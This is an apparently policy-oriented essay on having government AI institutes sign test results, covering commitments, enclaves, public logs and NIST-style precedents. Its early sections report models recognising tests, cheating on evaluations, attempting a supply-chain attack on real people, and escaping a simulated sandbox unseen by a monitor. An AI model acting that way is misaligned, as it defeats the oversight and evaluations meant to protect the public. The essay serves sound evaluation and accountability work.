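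Anthropic has tried to assess the effect on behaviour more directly by examining what happens inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the company gave Mythos 5.2 a high score for test awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. On a plain reading of Anthropic's scale, a high score means that the awareness shaped some concrete choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This is a good objection, because nobody can correct the test results without those two facts.

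Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the unauthorised actions that UK AISI disclosed in August. During a hacking test, Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

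An institute could therefore sign a count of attacks in a simulation with some confidence that the count is meaningful. A count of zero is much harder to interpret, particularly for a model that, in 96% of its runs, raises the possibility that it is being tested.

### Short access and changing versions

More time would help with several of these problems, but UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that faster release cycles leave less time for testing, while the tests needed to bring out a model's full abilities are getting longer and more expensive. Some tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens. The institute has built a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where it is still uncertain. This makes better use of a short access period but does not give testers more time.

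Testers need time to read transcripts as well as to make more attempts. UK AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may make it difficult to do the checking that a high-confidence result requires. Cheating had already significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. Late fixes may also go unverified, as GPT-5.5's final safeguards did. A signed statement should record such gaps, because a buyer may otherwise assume that the testers checked everything.

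The model also keeps changing after it is tested. If UK AISI had signed a statement in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could not complete the simulated attack on an industrial network, a newer snapshot with the same product name would have proved it wrong by May by succeeding three times. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its own estimates.

Some apparent changes between snapshots may still be luck. On the company network, the newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The industrial result is better evidence of a real improvement.

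The tested model can differ from the public one in configuration as well as version. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled and warned that the results do not describe them with those safeguards on, as in public use.

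### Wording that the evidence supports

If the testers kept good records, they can indefinitely defend a statement that a particular snapshot of a model scored X under given conditions, whatever later versions do. A statement that the model cannot do Y is harder to defend because it is a prediction about every future attempt, including attempts by people with more money, better tools and a newer version, and a single success disproves it. An institute could sometimes defend a narrower negative claim, for example that one snapshot failed hundreds of times at a budget where its performance had stopped improving, but few pre-deployment tests come close to being that thorough.

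UK AISI has already shown how to state a test result defensibly. In explaining its time horizons, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It specified that the estimate assumed the institute's own set-up, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its suite. The full statement is clumsy, but a sales team would find it hard to misuse without shortening it.

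The stated test conditions have to include which runs the testers counted. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the December tests, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped without triggering an alarm about 16% of the time (0.36 × 0.45). Both figures are correct, so a critic could quote the higher one and the developer the lower. The monitor in this experiment saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and the model's safeguards were off, so a report of either figure needs to include those details.

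Uncertainty from chance variation alone is no reason to refuse to sign a test result. Laboratories routinely sign calibration certificates for instruments that are slightly off, and they state the uncertainty next to the reading. The interval for Kimi K3 is an ordinary statement of uncertainty, and UK AISI and CAISI already print 95% intervals on a chart of another test in the same assessment.

The comparison with a thermometer works less well for the other problems, because a model can look up the answers or behave differently when it detects a test. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how much undetected cheating or test awareness changes a particular score, so the institute cannot include them in one margin of error. It can still record how many people read the transcripts, where it set the token limit, whether the score was still rising at that limit, and how often the model mentioned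 a test. If it knows the direction of an error, as it does with a capped score, it can state that too. An institute that included all this could honestly sign quite uncertain results, provided that it signed them as measurements and left out any verdict on safety.

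## What a government signature could cover and how it would work

An institute could sign any of four things: a notice that it had tested a certain model for certain dangers, the test results, the digital fingerprint of a report that stays secret, or an approval. Each commits the institute to more than the one before, though it does not always tell the public more.

### From a notice to an approval

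A signed notice might read: "Between 1 and 14 June we tested only whether this snapshot would help with hacking or chemical weapons." The hospital in the opening example could use it to check a developer's claim that government testers had examined the model, and to see that they had not tested its medical advice. The hospital would not learn how the model performed. Notices would be more useful if every evaluation had one. If the US centre had signed and numbered a notice for each of its 40-odd evaluations, outsiders would know what share of them it had reported on.

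With signed results, a reader could compare a developer's paraphrase with the original, and would notice when the developer had reported 20 hours of expert work as "over 10 hours".

A commitment is a published fingerprint of a secret report. If the institute later releases the report, anyone can confirm that the text has not changed since the date of the commitment. Until then, outsiders know only that the institute has fixed some text, and cannot tell whether it is a report. A commitment still binds the institute to more than published scores would, because it covers every sentence of the full report, including those the institute would never have put in a blog post.

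A signed approval would let a reader check who cleared the model and when. If the institute published its rule for approval, for example "no more than 50% on DualChem with safeguards on", the reader could also check the signed results against it. Without a public rule, the signature would prove only that the opinion came from the institute. An approval also concerns future use, so the institute would have to keep monitoring the model after signing.

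### The Kimi K3 assessment as a signed statement

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, from July 2026, already contains most of what a signed measurement needs. The table presents the assessment as a statement and marks what the institutes would have to add.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model identity | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 release, 2.8 trillion parameters. Fingerprint of the weights: none. To add: the exact model name that the service returned |
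| Access route | Remote, through a hosted service. To add: who ran the service |
| Test versions | ExploitBench, 41 tasks; "The Last Ones" (the simulated company network), 32 steps, 4 subnets, about 20 hosts. To add: a version number for each test and a fingerprint of the private files |
| Conditions | Company network: 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens; attacker starts with network access; no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. Kimi K3's own safeguards on. To add: reasoning effort |
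| Results | ExploitBench: 32.2% overall; arbitrary code execution (full control of the target) in 0 of 41 tasks. Company network: complete in 1 of 10 attempts; step 17 on average. Safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals: 0.3% to 45% for completing the network; 0% to 8.6% for full control on similar tasks. To add: an interval for the overall score |
| Issuers | UK AISI and CAISI, with one signature each |
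| Date | Signed on 23 July 2026. To add: the dates of the tests |
| Expiry | 27 July 2026, Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights |
| Withdrawal | Address of a public list showing whether the statement still stands |
| Limits | A measurement in simulation, with no judgement that the model is safe |

The access route is an inference, based on two facts: Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI said they ran only selected tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". The statement should include reasoning effort because, according to the Kimi launch post, maximum effort was the default and low- and high-effort modes would come later. Someone who repeated the test in the autumn at another setting might get a different score and wrongly conclude that the institutes had made a mistake.

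The 8.6% comes from the method used earlier for ten attempts. If the true success rate were 8.6%, 41 failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time. The calculation treats the 41 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. That is generous, because they all involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

The table leaves out the comparison that made the headlines. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, compared Kimi K3's 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which Shen described as unnamed. The institutes had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models. They could sign this comparison too, but they would have to list the models, their versions and that difference in treatment.

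It makes sense for both institutes to sign the assessment, because UK AISI lists it on its website as a joint evaluation. With both signatures, neither institute could change the text without the other. If one later withdrew its support, readers would see that the other had not.

### Expiry and withdrawal

A signed count remains true of the model that was tested, but the model may change later. Readers can see from an expiry date that the count may no longer describe the model in use.

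A four-day expiry, though short, would have suited Kimi K3. UK AISI had already announced that it would test the model on its usual basis once the weights were public. On the day of the release, Callahan (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* that people running their own copies would no longer face any safeguards in Moonshot's service. For a closed model, the institute could set the expiry at the next snapshot or after six months, whichever came first, though any such period is somewhat arbitrary.

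To withdraw a signed statement, the institute has to sign a notice of withdrawal and maintain a list where readers can look up each statement. Deleting the web page isn't enough, because the signature on every saved copy will still be valid. A reader who checks only the signature will miss the withdrawal. The notice should also give the reason, such as a flawed test, which undermines the result, or a newer snapshot of the model, which only makes the result out of date. Without a stated reason, a competitor could present either as a retraction.

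The history of UK AISI and CAISI's Kimi K3 assessment page shows why it would help to sign each version. The page data record an edit about five and a half hours after publication, in addition to the August update. Callahan's article and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* both described the model as assisting attacks "without pushback", a phrase that does not appear in the August text. The institutes may have removed it, or the journalists may have found it elsewhere. With a signed copy of each version, anyone could quickly check whether the page ever included the phrase.

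Readers would need software to do most of this checking. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes that such software show one of three verdicts on the machine that ran a model: Attested, Contested or Expired. In a small experiment, evidence with the expected fingerprints was marked Attested, evidence with a changed model fingerprint was marked Contested, and replayed old evidence was marked Expired. The experiment used an emulated security chip and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint, so it tested the procedure and not the security of any real hardware.

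### Which model did the institute test?

The model's identity is the hardest field to fill. A tester with a copy of the weights can compute their fingerprint, as CAISI could for GLM-5.2, but a tester who can only use the model through its developer's service cannot. The service may return a version name, but the developer chooses that name and can assign it to a different model.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can now fingerprint them. But outsiders still cannot show that the service was running those same weights when the institutes tested it for the July assessment.

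The simplest remedy is for the developer to supply the fingerprint. Before the test, it would hash the snapshot, sign the hash and give it to the institute, which would copy it into the statement, labelled "supplied by the developer". If the developer lied about the hash, a court or auditor who later obtained the snapshot could use the signed hash to prove it. At launch, the developer would also sign the fingerprint of the released model, so that buyers could see whether the two matched.

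The fingerprints often would not match, and buyers would learn little from a mismatch, because it would look the same whether the developer had made a trivial correction or retrained the model for months. The weights are also only part of a product. Developers would need to separately fingerprint the standing instructions, the safeguards and the software that runs the model, so that buyers could at least see which part had changed.

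The alternative is to have the hardware identify the model. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Its chip derives a signing key from secret numbers set at the factory. The chip fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, then signs the full set of fingerprints. A reader checks this signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. The reader no longer has to take the developer's word for what is running, but does have to trust that the manufacturer and the cloud company are not colluding. This identifies the model only if the enclave fingerprints the weights as well as the software, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment does.

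*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as of May 2026. None of their ordinary services let customers verify through an enclave which model had answered, although Amazon and Google both rent out the underlying technology. Ansari attributes this more to product decisions than to missing technology, and estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required such verification. Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning so that their systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back, but a third party cannot use these signatures to establish where an answer came from.

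### Tests inside secure enclaves

UK AISI tried an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Each side reviewed and approved the code before it ran. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and computing the answers took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest reaching agreement, even though they had nothing confidential at stake.

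In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had tried the same idea with a secret model and secret test questions. The company loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, into an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested it with a private set on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the responses.

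The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), puts the loss of computing speed below 5%, a figure it takes from NVIDIA. It also explains how each side can hide parts of its code from the other, while the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, however, rewriting Gemini's software to fit that rule was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's evidence, and outsiders could not check the operating system by rebuilding an identical copy and comparing fingerprints. These compromises matter little if the worry is that questions might leak into training by accident, but an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to rely on the company.

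An enclave's signature covers what ran on the machine, so an institute would still have to sign its own finding. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that fingerprints the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a record tying all three fingerprints to a single result. The record goes into a public log. If the hospital later uses the model inside another enclave, each answer comes with evidence that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log, so the hospital could tell whether it was using the model that was tested.

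The prototype was expensive to run. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors because its enclaves did not support graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without it and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the price, and the slower hardware accounted for the rest of the 48-fold difference. At that rate, one attempt at "The Last Ones" with the full 100 million tokens would cost $5,800. Schnabl and colleagues think that enclaves on suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

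They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered the share of general-knowledge questions it answered correctly from 58.9% to 51.4%. An enclave can sign evidence that the compressed model was made from the original, but the test score still applies only to the compressed version.

Size is a bigger obstacle for the models that governments care most about. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need at least 18 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Trask, Messing and colleagues list enclaves that span many chips as future work. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues include the enclave's software version in the signed record so that readers can reject results from versions with known flaws.

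### Mathematical proofs in place of trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied the idea to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer commits to a fixed set of hidden weights, runs the model on public questions and produces a proof that a model with those weights reached the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer. Because the questions are public, this version can't be used for a test such as DualChem.

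These proofs are still too slow for frontier models. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an established method took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, and the reader needed 2.36 seconds to check the proof. At one proof per question, DualChem's 600 questions would take about 65 hours to prove, and Llama-2-7B has one 400th of Kimi K3's parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it reveals values along a path through the network, and its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the established method.

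Checking can be slow as well. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's work layer by layer, and projects that checking a 12-layer model of GPT-2's width would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with the work split 12 ways. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses the related problem of proving how a developer trained a model. It covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but calculates its timings by adding up those of separate operations. Ansari estimates that proofs of this kind are five to ten years from practical use. A simulated cyber-attack would be even harder to prove, because the proof would have to cover the network under attack as well as the model.

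### Committing to a secret report

A commitment needs none of this machinery. Suppose that CAISI finishes a report on an unreleased model on 1 March and has good reason to keep it secret. It draws a random number r of 256 bits, puts it in front of the report and computes the fingerprint of the whole:

c = SHA-256(r, report)

CAISI then signs and publishes a short statement: "On 1 March we completed a report on this snapshot. The commitment to the report is c. We intend to open it by 1 September." It stores the report and r safely. To open the commitment in September, it publishes both, and any reader can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with c. CAISI cannot substitute a milder report, because that report's fingerprint would not match c.

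The random number r keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose the secret document were a single sentence, "The model completed the company network in 3 of 10 attempts", and CAISI hashed it without r. A journalist who guessed the wording could hash all eleven versions, from 0 to 10, and see which one matched. A longer report that follows a known template may be no safer. A success count and a percentage to one decimal place give 11 × 1,001 combinations, about 11,000, which a laptop could try in under a second. With r in front, the journalist would also have to guess one of 2^256 random numbers, and trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take more than 10^51 years.

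With this formula, the fingerprint will not match if CAISI later releases the report with two paragraphs blacked out. CAISI can avoid this by committing to each section separately, using a different random number for each. It hashes the sections' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains, which it signs. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. If the report had eight sections, CAISI could let readers verify the one on hacking by publishing that section, its random number and three other fingerprints, while keeping the section on biology secret.

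A commitment cannot force CAISI to reveal the report. If CAISI hasn't revealed it by the end of September, outsiders can see that it broke its promise, but they learn nothing about the model. If CAISI loses r, it cannot prove that the report matches the commitment. CAISI could reduce both risks by giving a copy of the report and r to a trusted outside body, which could check the commitment privately.

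CAISI could also cheat by signing two commitments, one to an alarming report and one to a reassuring report, and later opening whichever was more convenient. This would work if it had told nobody about the other commitment.

### Public logs

A public log makes that trick much harder. The institute submits every notice, result, commitment and withdrawal to a numbered list whose entries can't be deleted, and readers disregard anything that isn't on it. Anyone could then see two commitments for one test. The log also records when each entry arrived, so readers who checked it would notice if a thief with a stolen key backdated a statement.

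The web already works this way through certificate transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates behind the padlock in a browser. A website's owner can check the logs for a certificate that somebody obtained fraudulently. The logs also use a Merkle tree, so proving that an entry is among a million others takes only about 20 fingerprints, and an operator who removed an entry would change the fingerprint at the top. Outsiders have to save and compare those top fingerprints, because otherwise the operator could show different lists to different people. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) cites certificate transparency as a model for recording official checks on AI systems, along with in-toto and SCITT, two frameworks for signed records of how software was made.

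### Who signs results today, and who has proposed it

Ansari found that three cloud companies, Amazon, OpenAI and Google, offered services for evaluating models but did not cryptographically sign the results. (OpenAI was due to close its service on 30 November 2026.) Anyone a customer shows the report to has to trust that it is complete and unaltered. An ordinary signature would cost almost nothing, so the companies probably omit it because few customers have asked for one.

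Several researchers have come close to proposing that government testers sign their results. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed a signed, timestamped record for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. The record contains the AI's output, along with fingerprints of the application, the model and the scoring rules. Under this design, an agency signs an AI's assessment of people's work, whereas UK AISI and CAISI would be signing their own assessment of an AI.

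Nobody has yet publicly proposed that UK AISI or CAISI sign their own test results. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) comes nearest. It recommends a standard record for AI models, including version identifiers and evaluation scores, which the producer or "an accredited third party" would sign. A government institute could presumably be that third party, but the wording fits a private auditor equally well. NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined to run evaluations on protected data, so both governments have shown at least some interest in the enclave software.

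## Government bodies that already sign test results in other fields

Governments already sign their findings in several other fields, though doing so would be new for AI models. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has issued formal reports on its own measurements for decades. Other bodies sign certificates for encryption software and smart cards, or aircraft approvals.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | What the government issues | How it ends |
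|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST calibration | NIST | Customer | Report on one instrument, confidential for five years | Covers only the time of the test |
| NIST reference materials | NIST | Buyer, through the price | Public certificate with measured values | Expiry date, or a revised certificate |
| Cryptographic modules (US and Canada) | Accredited private laboratory | Vendor | Public validation certificate | Historical list after five years, or revocation |
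| Common Criteria (about 30 countries) | Licensed laboratory | Vendor | Public certificate of conformity | Usually five years, or withdrawal |
| NIST face recognition tests | NIST | NIST | Public scores for named products, no certificate | A newer report replaces the old one |
| Aircraft (US) | Largely the manufacturer | Manufacturer | Approval of the design | Grounding, suspension or revocation |

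### Measurements under NIST's name

A company that wants NIST to check a thermometer sends it in and pays a fee. *Policies, Services, Procedures, and Fees*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every instrument to have a unique identity, usually the maker's name and a serial number. NIST puts its own number on anything that arrives without one. The customer then receives a formal report, which generally gives the uncertainty of each value. If a law requires certification, NIST adds a letter that confirms it received and tested that item and identifies the report. This letter is very similar to the signed notice an AI institute could issue.

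The customer also accepts limits on using the report. The results apply only to the tested device at the time of the test, not to others of the same type. The customer may not use them to promote a product or to suggest that NIST endorses the device or "guarantees" its later performance. If NIST periodically calibrates a manufacturer's primary standards, the manufacturer may still say so. The customer agrees to these terms by placing an order, so NIST can rely on that agreement as well as a disclaimer. The public record shows no similar agreement behind UK AISI's warning that its tests are not safety certificates.

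Official test reports can be confidential. NIST promises in its *Calibrations Terms and Conditions* to keep the report confidential for five years, along with the data, the price and even the type of calibration. That suits a company checking its own thermometer, but if an AI institute did the same, a hospital considering an AI model still couldn't see the test results.

NIST also generally will not sign the affidavits and forms that outside bodies require for purchasing, as its quality manager told customers (Bruce, 2025). An AI institute would be wise to adopt the same rule, because a developer's form could easily contain a promise about safety. Bruce added that NIST assesses its measurement services internally and does not use third-party audits. Its measurements still get an outside check, because national metrology institutes regularly measure the same object and compare their results.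 UK AISI and CAISI could do this with any open-weight model.

NIST's reference materials are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their methods. They are a closer match for AI tests because they show how NIST treats numbers it is less sure of. NIST's *Certificate of Analysis Standard Reference Material 927f* covers a solution of protein from cows' blood, which clinical laboratories use to standardise protein tests. NIST measured the concentration in two ways and got 83.2 ± 0.7 and 87.6 ± 2.7 grams per litre. If the errors are independent, the difference of 4.4 has an uncertainty of √(0.7² + 2.7²), or about 2.8, so the two methods disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow.

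NIST printed both numbers but certified only the first, for which it had investigated or analysed every known or suspected source of bias. It labelled the second a reference value, meaning its best estimate from data that didn't meet the standard for certification, and defined it as the concentration found by that particular method. Most AI test scores would be reference values, since nobody can yet quantify how much they are affected by undetected cheating and by models' awareness of being tested. NIST's example suggests that a measurement agency can properly publish such results without certifying them.

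The certificate also contained a mistake in the uncertainty of the second value. NIST issued the certificate in June 2021 and amended it four months later. NIST recorded the date and nature of the change on the last page and promises to notify purchasers of any substantive change that affects the certification. By comparison, UK AISI and CAISI edited their Kimi K3 page without listing the changes.

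Certification of the protein solution expired on 30 June 2026, and would have ended earlier for any contaminated or modified sample. For materials already in use, NIST (2025) gives an expiry date only where instability might make the material unfit for its purpose. An AI model that its developer keeps updating would clearly meet that condition. NIST (2025) also warns in its terms of sale that it cannot confirm the condition of a sample from an unlicensed seller. A hospital that uses an open-weight model through a cloud company has a similar problem, because the company may have compressed the model.

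Some metrology institutes have begun signing their measurements digitally. PTB, Germany's national institute, has led work on a digital calibration certificate, a file in which each value, unit and uncertainty has its own labelled field. The institute's electronic seal, a signature that belongs to an organisation instead of a person, covers the whole file. A factory's software can check the seal and load the corrections without anyone retyping them. Adoption has been slow because laboratories and their customers have to agree on a format and change their software before they gain much.

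### A waterproof paint and a battery powder

NIST's caution about its name has a history. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history, describes how its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella on four walls in 1942. That December the bureau rated two walls "excellent" and two "good". Such tests normally ran for several years and this one had run for a summer, but the bureau did not label the report preliminary. The next June, after about eight months of exposure, it rated three walls good and one poor. The paint's promoter had a copy of the first report and probably never received the second.

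In June 1944, New York City's building board approved the paint and published the December report in full, although the bureau had marked it confidential. The board's account did not include the later result. After two national magazines praised the paint, more than 20,000 people wrote to the bureau about it. The director sent them a correction letter until the Commerce Secretary retracted it. The governor of Georgia had contacted the Secretary on behalf of would-be distributors.

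Nobody disputed the measurements. The problem was that a favourable early result stayed in circulation after a worse one had replaced it, and the same could happen with test results for an early snapshot of an AI model. A signature would only have made the December report more impressive. The New York board needed an expiry date on the report and a public list where it could look the report up.

The bureau had long tried to avoid such episodes by keeping brand names out of its publications unless the manufacturers consented. If it named a product that failed, the maker would complain of unfair treatment, and if it praised one, its competitors would. If it condemned a whole class of products, each maker could claim that its own was different.

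The battery additive AD-X2 was an example of that last problem. Its seller, Jess Ritchie, claimed that the powder could double or triple the life of a car battery. The bureau had already published a notice that such additives did not work, and Ritchie wanted an exemption. The bureau tested AD-X2 repeatedly and found no benefit. According to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, more than 20 senators became involved, and in March 1953 a new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, demanded that the bureau's director, Allen Astin, resign.

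Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave with Astin. Weeks backed down and let the National Academy of Sciences review the tests, and the Academy upheld them without reservation, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). Astin stayed for another 16 years. The government still lifted its fraud order against Ritchie, and Weeks never officially acknowledged that the bureau had been right.

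In 1952 the bureau spent about $25,000, or 0.05% of its budget, on testing for regulators. A signature would not have protected Astin, since everyone knew where the findings came from. Good records helped, because the academy could examine them. CAISI's reports on Chinese models have not put it in Astin's position, because no US senators represent the companies concerned.

### Private laboratories and government certificates

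Governments can also leave the testing to others and sign the results. In 1995, NIST and the Canadian government set up a programme to validate cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory to test the module against a published standard, FIPS 140. Officials then review the report and issue the certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains that US agencies have to treat data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to pay for the test.

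NIST's *Validated Modules* advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number, then compare the letter with the official online list, which gives the validated version and, where relevant, the operating environment. If the two don't match, the vendor is not offering a validated product. The hospital could check an AI model the same way if the institutes kept such a list.

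NIST states that it has not verified the vendors' descriptions of their modules and that it does not assess a supplier's reliability or ownership. It also requires accredited laboratories that put its accreditation mark on a report to include a warning that clients must not claim endorsement by any US agency.

A certificate can be revoked or moved to the historical list. Nobody may cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance. A move to the historical list usually means only that the certificate is more than five years old or that the rules have changed. Agencies should not put a module with a historical certificate into a new system, but they may keep one in an old system after weighing the risk. NIST scheduled all certificates under the previous version of the standard to move to this list after 21 September 2026. An AI institute would also need to distinguish flawed results from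 outdated ones.

The programme's great weakness is that it is slow. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimated that validation could easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, with a wait of nearly two years before the government's review began. The programme started accepting modules under the new standard in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by the time Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* described the backlog, after an announcement in February 2024.

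Under the announcement, modules already in the queue could receive a provisional certificate. NIST explains that officials review these "interim" modules only for completeness and that their certificates expire sooner, but that they appear on the same active list as the rest. Laboratories had tested the modules, and NIST marks the certificates as interim. Still, the government signed work that its officials had not fully examined, to avoid an even longer queue. An AI institute that promised a signed result for every model would be tempted to do the same just before a big launch.

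The backlog may since have eased. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026), written on behalf of a vendor, reports that the programme had spent the past year working to reduce it. NIST (2026) blames the delays partly on faster software releases and is trying to automate more of the review. Frontier AI would strain such a system further. With a two-year wait, the December 2024 joint report on OpenAI's o1 would be coming out now, when hardly any buyers need it.

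Common Criteria is an international scheme with a similar division of labour, but it covers a wider range of products, including smart cards, operating systems and firewalls. The vendor or its customers first write down which threats the product should resist and in what conditions, and a licensed laboratory then tests it against that list. A correct certificate can therefore be of little use to a buyer who faces a threat not on the list. Many countries accept one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding levels of testing.

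Evaluations at even the more demanding levels have missed serious flaws. In 2017 researchers showed that certified chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys, which let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. In 2024 NinjaLab, a French security company, described another flaw in Infineon's chips, which had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. AI testers lack the mature standard that these evaluators had, and AI models, unlike chips, can change their behaviour when they detect a test.

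### Public scores without a certificate

In NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit software free of charge, and NIST runs it on images the developers never see. NIST then publishes error rates for each named algorithm, but it sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. The only digital signature in the process is from the developer, which has to sign its submission so that NIST can tell who sent it.

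These public scores have been influential. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms and found that many of them falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms did much better than others, and because NIST named them all, a police force or an airport could see which ones. The weak point is again that a company can submit one version and sell another.

NIST is now extending this approach to other kinds of AI. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers volunteer their models, and outside organisations can contribute data that nobody else sees. NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard showing each eligible model's name, the dataset, task, metric,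 score and a measure of uncertainty. The plan does not include signing these results cryptographically.

NIST's *FAQs* for the platform warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and repeat that the agency doesn't endorse any product. They also promise that NIST will protect the models and data as sensitive government information. So one part of NIST has committed in advance to publishing named results from secret tests, while another part, the US centre, has published almost nothing of its own on unreleased American models. A score for hacking is more sensitive than one for reading genomics images, which may justify some of the difference, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding the fact that a test took place.

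NIST's general rules for AI challenges also let participants publicise their own results and reprint NIST's charts unaltered, with credit, but forbid them to use rankings in advertising. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could cite UK AISI's figures but could not advertise that the British government had ranked its model safest. A signature would make it easy to enforce the rule against altering charts.

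### Approving the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. It has far more power than either AI institute, because a new airliner may not carry passengers without its certificate. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some people employed and paid by the manufacturer to check compliance on its behalf.

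For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched too high. In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees during testing, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. Key FAA officials did not know about the increase. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings later triggered MCAS on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

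China, the European Union and others grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. American airlines could not fly it again until the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

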